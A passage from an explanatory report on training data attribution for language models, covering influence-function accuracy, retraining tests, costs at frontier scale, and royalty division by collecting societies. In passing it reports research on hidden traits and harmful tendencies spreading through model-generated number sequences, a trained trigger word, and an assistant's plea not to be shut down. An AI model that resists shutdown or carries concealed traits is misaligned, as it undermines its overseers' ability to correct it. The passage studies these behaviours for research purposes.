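| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
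| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar for facts. Plain gradient similarity was always the worst.

Reflexives were easy for BM25, because searching for "himself" finds the sentences that contain it. But its low score on facts is partly a result of the test. The ranking used the contrast between a right and a wrong answer, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". "Paris" cancels out, so BM25 only compares "France" with "Germany". It did much better when the ranking used the correct sentence alone.

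Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach a model to match "boy" with "his". Models trained on less text had much higher precision for reflexives, while models trained on more text had more of these related sentences in their top ten. Attribution may therefore be working even when precision is low, because the model may have learned from indirect evidence.

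Some misses look more like errors. Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts contained both names. Another 22% had no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame their decision to rescale all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

Deleting the evidence reduced accuracy much more for grammar than for facts. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. For facts, the deletions covered every sentence containing both names in the fact, and sentences containing only one if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell 3.7 points from 18.8% on Common Corpus and 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia. These two results include only facts whose names appeared together in at least ten sentences.

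The filtered model got 261 Wikipedia facts wrong that the full model got right. But its score fell by only 3.2 points on 3,221 facts, a net loss of about 100, so it must also have gained roughly 160. Rival answers may explain some of these gains, as in the Prague example. Chance may explain others, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders and each was trained only once. If chance produced many of the gains, it probably produced some of the losses too, and the methods were then partly tested on finding evidence for changes that the deletion hadn't caused.

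A sentence also had to contain both names to count as a hit, although the researchers had deleted some sentences with only one. The 26% therefore probably understates how much of the deleted text the methods found. Even so, a person reading the top ten results for a fact would usually find only two or three sentences that mention both names.

### Evidence from larger models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, but the top documents often showed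 how to solve such problems.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may not have included the documents that taught a model some of these facts. The percentages also measure whether the top documents contain the answer, not whether removing them would change the model's answer. Ruis and colleagues tested removal on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. They did not retrain the 35-billion-parameter model.

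DATE-LM tests each method on a more practical task, choosing data for further training. A partly trained model with a billion parameters was trained for another 200 steps on the selected data. Its average accuracy on seven tests was 49.8% with random data and 50.3% with data chosen by either gradient similarity or BM25, even though gradient similarity took 11 times as much compute. Data chosen by a simple classifier for educational text gave the best result, 50.6%.

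DATE-LM also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on selected examples and tested it on general knowledge, school maths and difficult reasoning. Both gradient methods did slightly worse than random selection on all three, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Selecting examples by comparing the model's internal states worked best. Across all of the benchmark's tasks, which also include finding toxic training examples, no method was consistently best.

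Llama 3 8B appears to be the largest model that anyone has retrained to test attribution, but the retraining only fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. For pretraining, the largest seems to be the 1.38-billion-parameter model in the STRIDE comparison, which was trained on 18 billion tokens. No one has used retraining to check Grosse and colleagues' rankings for a 52-billion-parameter model.

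## Where do the approximations break down?

Influence scores often don't match the results of retraining, and much of the mismatch comes from assumptions that real training doesn't meet. The influence formula assumes the model has reached a minimum of its loss, and trajectory methods treat each later update as linear. Researchers have measured the error that several of these assumptions cause, mostly on small models.

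### Stopping before the minimum

The usual derivation assumes a *convex* loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining from scratch can end at a different one.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between retraining and influence functions into five parts:

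| Part | What differs from full retraining |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Training resumes from the finished model, not from random parameters |
| Proximity | Damping penalises moving away from the finished model |
| Non-convergence | The model tries to keep its current predictions, not to fit the data better |
| Linearization | A straight-line estimate replaces the actual solution |
| Solver | The software only roughly calculates the effect of the inverse Hessian |

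Warm start, proximity and non-convergence change what the score measures, while linearization and solver errors make it less accurate. In tests on tasks from simple regression to a two-layer language model, the first three caused most of the disagreement. For the language model, non-convergence contributed most because training had stopped early.

With those changes, the question becomes how the finished model would adjust if its loss on one document had to rise slightly while its parameters and other predictions stayed nearly the same. Bae and colleagues call the answer the *proximal Bregman response function*. This is the target that Grosse and colleagues later accepted for language models. The table shows how well influence functions predicted it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using rank correlations:

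| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.45 in either direction. None of the results for retraining from scratch is clearly different from zero.

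Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions therefore accurately estimate a different quantity, and that these estimates still help to find mislabelled or especially influential examples. This is a good defence for debugging, where a person can check whatever the method finds, but a weaker one for claims about how a model would have turned out without some of its data, because the penalties keep the adjusted model close to the existing one. In their digit experiments, linearization error also rose sharply with the share of examples deleted.

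Convexity may matter less than it first appears. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without assuming it. The paper differentiates through a run of stochastic gradient descent and proves that the result approaches the influence formula if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the parameters settle at any local minimum. The result can also include a component along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat, but this hardly affected predictions in the paper's tests. In a small regression, the derivative through training and the influence formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The loss can therefore have many local minima, but the model still has to train long enough to settle at one, which language models rarely do.

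### Learning rates and long training runs

Trajectory methods follow the training run, so they don't need the model to reach a minimum of the loss. They have other errors, which Deng and colleagues sort into three classes. *Configuration errors* occur when the formula doesn't match the training procedure the developer used. *Algorithm errors* come from approximations, such as treating each update as linear. *System errors* include rounding and small differences between runs on the same hardware, and they also affect retraining.

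The largest configuration error was using a formula for plain SGD on models trained with AdamW. The table compares that formula with AdamW-influence, using the rank correlation with measured effects:

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
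| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using a formula that matched the optimizer always helped, but the learning rate mattered about as much. For the image classifier trained at the higher learning rate, the correlation was six times higher with the matching formula but still close to zero.

These are also favourable conditions. The measured effects come from leaving a document out of a single training step, so random variation between runs hardly matters. Predicting the results of full retraining without the document would be harder.

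A higher learning rate makes the error build up faster. Suppose leaving out a document shifts the parameters by $\delta$. At the next step, the gradient changes by $H\delta$ plus a remainder roughly proportional to $\delta^2$, which the method ignores. A higher learning rate makes $\delta$ larger, and the update also multiplies the ignored remainder by the learning rate. Each later step carries the earlier errors forward and adds a new one.

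The estimates are therefore best for documents that the model saw last. On the image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked documents almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, whatever the learning rate, and did worse the earlier a document appeared. The Llama run had just 64 steps, whereas pretraining has many thousands, so scores for documents from early in pretraining could be much less accurate. The learning rates were also low. In a separate experiment on another dataset, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model at almost seven times the highest rate in the table.

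The optimizer mismatch has a remedy that works on models of up to a billion parameters. For the linear approximation, a formula that needs no retraining estimates the error in each predicted parameter change, but it does not correct the errors. On image classifiers, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

Another approach is to predict a document's effect only a few training steps ahead. In experiments, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$. Such short-range predictions are useful for choosing data while a model trains, but they can't explain the behaviour of a finished model whose relevant documents came much earlier.

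### Different models from the same data

Ordinary retraining also changes the model by chance, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing a document raises the loss on "Warsaw" by 0.001 on average, but the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

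*Distributional attribution* predicts how removing data changes the whole range of models that training could produce. It takes several trained models, shifts each by the estimated influence of the removed data, and compares the models before and after the shift. This can reveal effects that don't show up in the average. For example, every model trained with a document might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, while half of those trained without it give 0 and the other half give 1. Removing the document then leaves the average probability unchanged, but any one model's probability differs by 0.5.

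In an artificial regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. They also predicted which images to remove from a digit classifier's training data to make its results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. So distributional attribution has passed direct tests, though only on small networks. It also needs several trained models, but a developer usually has only one finished language model to explain.

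### Documents removed together

Adding up influence scores gives an inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing a group of documents, partly because the Hessian includes curvature from those documents. Without them the loss is flatter, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts.

Suppose the total curvature in some direction is 10, and two similar documents supply 4 each. Both have a gradient of 1 in that direction. Curvature here is a sum over documents and not an average, so there is no factor of $1/n$:

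| Method | Calculation | Estimated parameter change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | $1/10 + 1/10$ | 0.20 |
| Rescaled influence functions | $1/6 + 1/6$ | 0.33 |
| Newton step for the whole group | $2/2$ | 1.00 |

The Newton step uses the curvature that remains after removing both documents. It is usually much more accurate, but it requires a new calculation for every group. As a compromise, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose calculating a Newton step for each document alone and adding the results. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each document's ordinary score by $1-h$, where $h$ is the fraction of the relevant curvature that the document supplies (0.4 in the example).

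The rescaled scores were tested on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training data removed. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing data, and on photographs of cats and dogs they even ranked the groups of removed examples in the wrong order. The rescaled scores were close to the results of retraining in nearly every case.

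But all these tests used logistic regression. Rescaling also accounts for the curvature that each document supplies but not for the overlap between documents, so in the example it still predicts only a third of the change that the Newton step does. Rubinstein and Hopkins guarantee accuracy only when documents overlap little, which is unlikely for the thousand statements about Warsaw. Heavy damping also makes the correction smaller, because each document then supplies a smaller share of the total curvature.

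*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* deals with overlap more directly. It adds a term for every pair of documents in the group $S$:

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $H_f$ describes how the query curves. The term is usually large and positive when two documents push the model in similar directions. On six small models, with groups chosen to contain similar examples, it raised the rank correlation with retraining by as much as 0.67.

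The same study also used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B, taking 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks:

| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary influence functions | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| With pairwise term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Examples with high individual scores tend to resemble each other, so picking the highest scores gives a lot of repetition. That may also be why gradient methods did slightly worse than random selection in DATE-LM. In a test on a fairly large model, the pairwise term helped with choosing useful data, but the test did not cover predicting the effect of removing a group.

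Neither correction helps much when the model has learned something so well that the documents' gradients are close to zero. Rescaling a tiny score leaves it tiny, and the pairwise term is a product of two tiny numbers. This may partly explain why repetition hurts attribution. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented functions, EK-FAC found 70% of the relevant documents when each fact had one document, but 45% when each had fifty.

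### Gradients that are too large or too small

The size of a gradient can affect a ranking more than its direction does. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Yu and colleagues use the gradient of the *negative log-odds* instead of the gradient of the usual loss. At $p = 0.95$, the usual gradient is only a twentieth of the log-odds one, but at $p = 0.01$ the two are nearly equal. Text to which the model assigns a low probability can therefore dominate a ranking based on the usual gradient, even if that low probability has nothing to do with the query.

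Length adds to the problem. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) points out that outliers are especially troublesome in language modelling because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. When Chang and colleagues didn't rescale gradients to the same magnitude, long irrelevant passages often ranked highly. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares only gradient directions so that long answers don't dominate (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026).

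Rescaling can overcorrect, however. Suppose the tokens' gradients are all the same size and at right angles to each other, and only the gradient for "Warsaw" points in the query's direction. After rescaling, a four-token passage containing "Warsaw" scores $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, while a hundred-token passage containing it scores $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A bare place name and date would then outrank a full explanation of Poland's capital. This would explain the very short texts among Sindlinger and colleagues' top results.

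In fine-tuned models, scoring individual tokens avoids some of this trade-off. Yu and colleagues found every relevant document in one test by combining log-odds with each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Log-odds alone found 35%, and token selection alone found 30%. Log-odds also improved the results of retraining on real facts for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

### Several stages of training

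Post-training changes the model's parameters, so the finished assistant is no longer near a minimum of the pretraining loss, and it isn't obvious which stage's loss the Hessian should describe. A pretraining document's gradient may also be very different in the assistant from what it was when the model first learned from that document.

Scores can remain predictive after a small amount of further training. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, TRAK scores calculated on GPT-2 before fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores calculated afterwards. But that test didn't trace an assistant's behaviour back to pretraining. Deng and colleagues mention a method for estimating the effect of a whole training stage, though it doesn't fully model AdamW's effect on individual documents.

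Attribution can also mislead within a single training stage. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how supervised fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to select the 2.5% of training examples that seemed to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% that seemed to discourage it most.

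Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the prompts and rewrote the replies as refusals, the models declined to answer far more often. Rewriting random examples in the same way had a smaller effect.

The scores evidently identified prompts relevant to the behaviour, but they didn't predict what would happen if those examples were removed. Perhaps the remaining examples, or pretraining, taught much the same thing. Rewriting gives developers a tested way to change the behaviour, but it doesn't make the original scores better estimates of its cause.

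### Learning from the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set, because the model writes its own attempts during training. Leaving out one attempt changes the model slightly and may change the attempts it writes later, so the counterfactual differs in data as well as parameters. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a critical gap in attribution research, and uses attribution to filter out attempts that may contain faulty reasoning.

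*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the association, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the attempts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

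In an earlier, very similar experiment, retraining without the attempts that had earned a bonus lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

Gradient methods identified the attempts that earned a bonus for writing "QZXBT" four to five times as often as chance, but so did ranking attempts by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt and updates the model only if their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, and therefore larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, rather than the attempts that taught it this behaviour.

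Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each attempt, using new attempts from a saved checkpoint. Each method was scored by how often it ranked an attempt with the behaviour above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After a correction for how predictable the text was, gradient direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs. With another sample of attempts from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

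The gradient of the "QZXBT" token was the only one that pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs, and it did so only when the query used the token as it occurred in real replies. Scoring tokens may therefore work better here too, but it has not been tested as a remedy.

### Synthetic data and hidden traits

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Attribution on the student can at best identify the synthetic documents that influenced its behaviour. Tracing that behaviour back to the teacher's training data requires access to that data and a second round of attribution, which adds its own errors.

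Training documents may also show no sign of the behaviour they produce. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student model, built from the same base model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also spread through number sequences, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

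A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $v$. On any text, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jv$, where $J$ describes how the outputs change with the parameters. If the student takes a small step to match those outputs, its parameters change by about $\eta J^\top J v$. The dot product of this change with $v$ is

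$$\eta\, v^\top J^\top J v = \eta \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If $v$ is the change that made the teacher favour owls, training the student on numbers the teacher generated can produce the same change in the student. The argument requires both to start from the same model, and the trait generally did not spread when their base models differed.

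Keyword and embedding searches would miss these documents, because a list of numbers doesn't resemble a statement about owls. Gradient methods could in principle detect them, since the numbers push the parameters in a relevant direction. But the effect is spread over 10,000 sequences, so each one would probably score very low, and only their combined effect would be large. Developers can largely prevent this kind of transfer by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's, although that doesn't help them trace a trait the student has already acquired.

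## What does attribution cost at frontier scale, and what is skipped to afford it?

Gradient methods compute a gradient for every document they score. This takes a forward pass through the model to find the loss on the document, then a backward pass to find how each parameter affects that loss. Training on the document takes the same two passes, so computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. According to Choe and colleagues, this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model.

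Developers can't simply reuse the gradients from training, because the software normally adds up the gradients of all the documents in a batch and keeps only the total. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can save each document's gradient during training, which slows training by about 17%. But each saved gradient describes the model at that step, and *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual influence formula needs gradients from the finished model.

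### Computing the gradients

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, timed a newer library on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200s (Nvidia chips with 141 GB of memory each). The last column extends their EK-FAC speeds to a trillion tokens, which is a billion documents of 1,000 tokens:

| Model size | Plain gradient comparison, passages per second | EK-FAC, passages per second | H200-hours per trillion tokens, EK-FAC |
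|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 337 | 6,400 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 116 | 19,000 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 38.6 | 56,000 |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 7.2 | 300,000 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.6 | 390,000 |

A thousand chips would therefore take almost two weeks for the 72-billion-parameter model, or about six months for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. These are rough extrapolations, because each timed run covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens.

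Part of dattri-LLM's speed comes from compressing the gradients before estimating the curvature, which Bergson's EK-FAC estimates at full size. On the 3-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 116 passages per second and Bergson's EK-FAC processed one. For plain gradient comparison, which doesn't use curvature, the gap was only about fourfold. Memory also limits the size of model that each method can handle. On one machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, Quirke and colleagues could run plain gradient comparison on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC on nothing larger than 14 billion.

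The most accurate method, MAGIC, is infeasible for pretraining at frontier scale because, according to Quirke and colleagues, it takes as much computation as three to five training runs.

### Storing them

At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 GB, and a billion of them fill 140 exabytes. The table shows what compression saves, using the cloud storage price that Choe and colleagues gave in 2024, about $0.03 per terabyte per hour:

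| Stored for each document | Size for a billion documents | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 140 exabytes | $37 billion |
| 4,096 numbers for each of 560 weight matrices | 4.6 petabytes | $1.2 million |
| 65,536 numbers in all | 131 terabytes | $34,000 |
| 4,096 numbers in all | 8 terabytes | $2,200 |

The second row matches the compression setting in Liu and colleagues' tests at 72 billion parameters. "Compressed to 4,096 numbers" can thus refer to two sizes that differ 560-fold. Estimates from different papers also use different numerical precision. Cheng and colleagues calculate that 60 billion passages at 16,384 numbers each would take about a petabyte, which is right only at one byte per number. At two bytes per number, they would take about two petabytes, which a large developer could still afford.

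Storing gradients in an index saves compute when there are many queries. EK-FAC's gradients are too large to store, so the software recomputes them for every batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that using EK-FAC to score a billion tokens against 256 queries on Llama 3 8B would take 11,300 A100-hours. At the speeds they measured for LoGra, building a compressed index would take about 59 A100-hours, and the 256 queries would then take under two more.

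That index filled 3.5 terabytes, several hundred times the size of the text. Choe and colleagues argue that storage is much cheaper than computation, but storage is a recurring cost. At the prices they use, storing the index for a little over three months costs as much as computing it. A developer with only occasional questions might do better to delete the index and recompute it when needed.

Compression also loses information. When Chang and colleagues varied the number of values per passage, results for their two smaller models had begun to level off at 65,536. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that point, but the researchers didn't have enough memory to go further. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they kept only some entries of each gradient. Going from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer improved agreement with retraining on all three models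 they tested, but took two to three times as long.

Quirke and colleagues maintain a leaderboard that shows how much a cheap method can give up. They fine-tune GPT-2, remove the 1% of training data that a method ranks highest for a query, and retrain. The third column shows how much more the loss on the query rises than after a random removal. These are the figures from Quirke and colleagues' October 2026 release:

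| Method | LDS | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.93 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| BM25 | 0.22 | 0.062 |
| TrackStar, without its optimizer correction | 0.28 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.16 | 0.021 |

TrackStar differs from EK-FAC in more than compression, so its weaker result can't be attributed to compression alone. On the removal test, TrackStar's compressed gradient index did no better than BM25, a keyword search that needs no gradients. That test used a small fine-tuned model, and TrackStar beat BM25 in Chang and colleagues' tail-patch tests on a much larger one. Even so, a gradient method isn't necessarily worth the extra computation.

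### Scoring fewer documents

One way to reduce computation is to skip the gradients for most of the training data. For Llama 3 8B, Choe and colleagues scored a random billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. That is less than 0.01% of the amount of text Meta trained on, and they had to assume that most of it was in the training data. Some of the top-ranked passages had no visible connection to the model's output, possibly because the sample contained nothing closer, they suggest.

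If a developer scores one document in 200 and a thousand documents name Poland's capital, the sample will include about five of them, enough to show what kind of text matters. The sample will almost certainly miss a fact that appears in only one document. Sampling therefore suits questions about types of text much better than questions about particular authors, since 199 in 200 authors would get no score.

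Screening uses a keyword or embedding search to pick perhaps 10,000 candidates for each query, and the gradient method ranks only those. With documents of 1,000 tokens, this takes about three H200-hours per query on the 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 300,000 to score all one billion documents. The saving shrinks as queries accumulate, because each one needs its own candidates. After 100,000 queries with different candidates, screening has used as much compute as scoring every document once.

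The bigger problem is that the filter can discard influential text. A keyword filter would have dropped many of the influential sentences in Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments, and the number sequences that made a model favour owls. The ranking would still look convincing because every passage would be on topic.

### Using part of the model, or a smaller one

The backward pass makes up about two-thirds of the work, and computing gradients for only the last few layers avoids most of that pass. But Choe and colleagues cite two studies in which a subset of layers failed to capture a document's overall influence. Most large-scale methods still leave out part of the model. Chang and colleagues excluded the layer that turns tokens into numbers, and Liu and colleagues' speed tests excluded both that layer and the one that turns the model's final state into predictions.

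Attribution software can leave out much more of a model than its users intend. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Quirke and colleagues report that neither Bergson nor Kronfluence, another attribution library, covers the experts when a model stores them in the fused format that recent models use. The experts usually hold most of the parameters, so the scores would leave out most of the model.

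Another option is to run the attribution on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets and checked whether the sets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, mostly tracked the larger one closely, and could do so even on tests where they did no better than guessing. Models trained with 370 times less computation still tracked it on four of six tests, but less closely on the other two, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both involve answering questions.

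These results concern whole training sets, not single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, attribution scores from a model a thousand times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as scores from the large model itself (an LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). Neither LDS is high, and better attribution methods might lose more accuracy from using the smaller model.

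A small language model can be a misleading stand-in for a large one. In Grosse and colleagues' study, anyone using the 810-million-parameter model this way would have traced the assistant's plea not to be shut down to passages about bishops and coalition governments. Small stand-ins are probably safer for choosing broad mixtures of training data than for explaining behaviour that appears only in large models.

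### Grouping by source

Averaging attribution scores over many documents reduces noise, so a smaller sample can be enough. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of the pretraining data support social reasoning in the open model OLMo 3 7B. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so they sorted documents into 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as customer support, and averaged the TrackStar scores in each of the 576 combinations.

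Even this took about 37,000 H200-equivalent hours in total, according to the project's website, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026). The run covered 5.7 million documents with 10.5 billion tokens, which is under half a percent of the documents in the corpus. At dattri-LLM's EK-FAC speed for a model of this size, the same text would take fewer than 300 hours. The larger figure covers the full pipeline and queries from several benchmarks, so the gap isn't due to software speed alone. But budgets based only on speed tests are likely to be much too low.

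Matlin and colleagues checked their results by making the model unlearn selected documents. Unlearning the 200 highest-ranked documents on a topic lowered accuracy on a social reasoning test by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. On three comparison tests, the difference was smaller, absent or reversed. The method also found relevant documents for two other open models. However, different groups of documents mattered for those models, so a map of one model's data can't be reused for another.

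A group average doesn't show how much each document in the group contributed, or how much the group contributed in total. The sample took up to 10,000 documents from each combination regardless of how many the corpus contained, so a very common type of text with a modest average could contribute more overall than a rare type with a high one. Anyone dividing money between groups would have to multiply each group's average by the number of documents that group has in the corpus.

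### Who can run it

In research done in June 2024, Cheng and colleagues concluded that attribution was no longer infeasible for frontier models, but stressed that nobody had tried it on one or knew how much the shortcuts would reduce accuracy. They expected an efficient and accurate demonstration in two to five years, between mid-2026 and mid-2029. No developer appears to have published one yet.

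The largest published study by a frontier developer is still Anthropic's 2023 work on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, covered all the pretraining text of an 8-billion-parameter model. The 2026 runs at 72 and 110 billion parameters tested software and did not investigate the origins of any behaviour. OpenAI's public work uses other methods. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) traces bad replies to features inside the model instead of to documents, and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies documents about AI behaviour by training models on them.

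Developers may well be doing more in private. Cheng and colleagues argue that they have good reasons to use attribution internally, for finding bad data and choosing better data, and equally good reasons not to offer it to the public. It would reveal training data that competitors could copy and that copyright owners could sue over. What outsiders can do depends on what the developer releases:

| Available to outsiders | What they can run |
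|---|---|
| Weights, training data and checkpoints, as for OLMo | Any method they can afford |
| Weights only, as for Llama and Qwen | Gradient methods on text they supply; SOURCE and MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning |
| The service only | Searches of public text for passages that match the output |

An outsider who has only the model's weights can compute an influence score for any page, including one the model never saw. The score estimates what training on the page would do, so it can't show that the developer used the page. Public summaries of training data don't fill this gap. Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 names the company's web crawler and gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026, but an author would need the actual documents and the weights to calculate anything.

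Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could run attribution themselves and show results only for data they are willing to disclose, or could name the sources without showing the text. Either compromise would protect trade secrets. But if a developer leaves undisclosed documents out of the results, the remaining sources will seem to account for more of the model's behaviour than they do, and nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

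## How do collecting societies divide a pool when most uses go unrecorded?

Collecting societies have long paid authors without knowing exactly whose work people used. A *collecting society* licenses many rightsholders' works together and divides the income among them. It often sells *blanket licences*, which let a customer use anything in the catalogue for a set period. A pub with such a licence rarely records which songs it plays.

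When Australia began letting schools and universities copy published works for a fee in 1980, it required them to keep full records so that the copies could be counted, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Copyright Agency Limited v Queensland Department of Education*. But keeping full records is tedious, and people generally leave things out. Screenrights' *What Programs Receive Royalties*, an undated guide from the Australian society for film and television, explains that good records from a few institutions over a short time were more accurate and cheaper to collect than full records.

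### From licence fee to payment

Australian schools pay Copyright Agency, the society for text and images, a flat A$13 per student each year. According to its *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026), the society took 14.9% of the A$54 million for 2026 for administration and 1.5% for a cultural fund, which left A$45.1 million. It split this into *distribution pools*, sums it holds until it divides them among rightsholders. Publications got 89%, artists 6%, writers in periodicals and collections 3%, and a music society 2%.

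Because the pool is fixed, each author's payment depends on how much everyone else's work gets used. Licence revenue from Australian education rose from A$36.8 million to A$41.1 million in the two years to June 2025, according to Screenrights' *Year in Review 2024-25* (2025). Usage records rose from 23 million to 40 million over the same period, so revenue per record fell from about A$1.58 to A$1.03, before expenses.

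Societies usually divide a pool by points. The April 2026 *Distribution Policy* of PRS for Music, the British society for songwriters and music publishers, gives an example in which £10,000 is divided among the 1,000 minutes of music a radio station plays. Each minute earns one point at night, two in the afternoon and three in the morning, when most people listen. The station's music adds up to 1,900 points, so each point is worth £5.26. A three-minute song earns about £16 at night and £47 in the morning.

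The society then has to match each reported title to a registered work. Software does this for about 90% of radio use. Staff search for the rest by hand, but only once the use of a work is worth at least £3. If the use is still worth less than £3 after three years, PRS for Music spreads the money over the works it identified.

Fixed rules divide the money for a work among its owners. For television programs copied by Australian schools, Screenrights' *Distribution Policy* (2024) allocates 68.5% to the film, 22.1% to the script, 7.4% to the music and 2% to the sound recordings.

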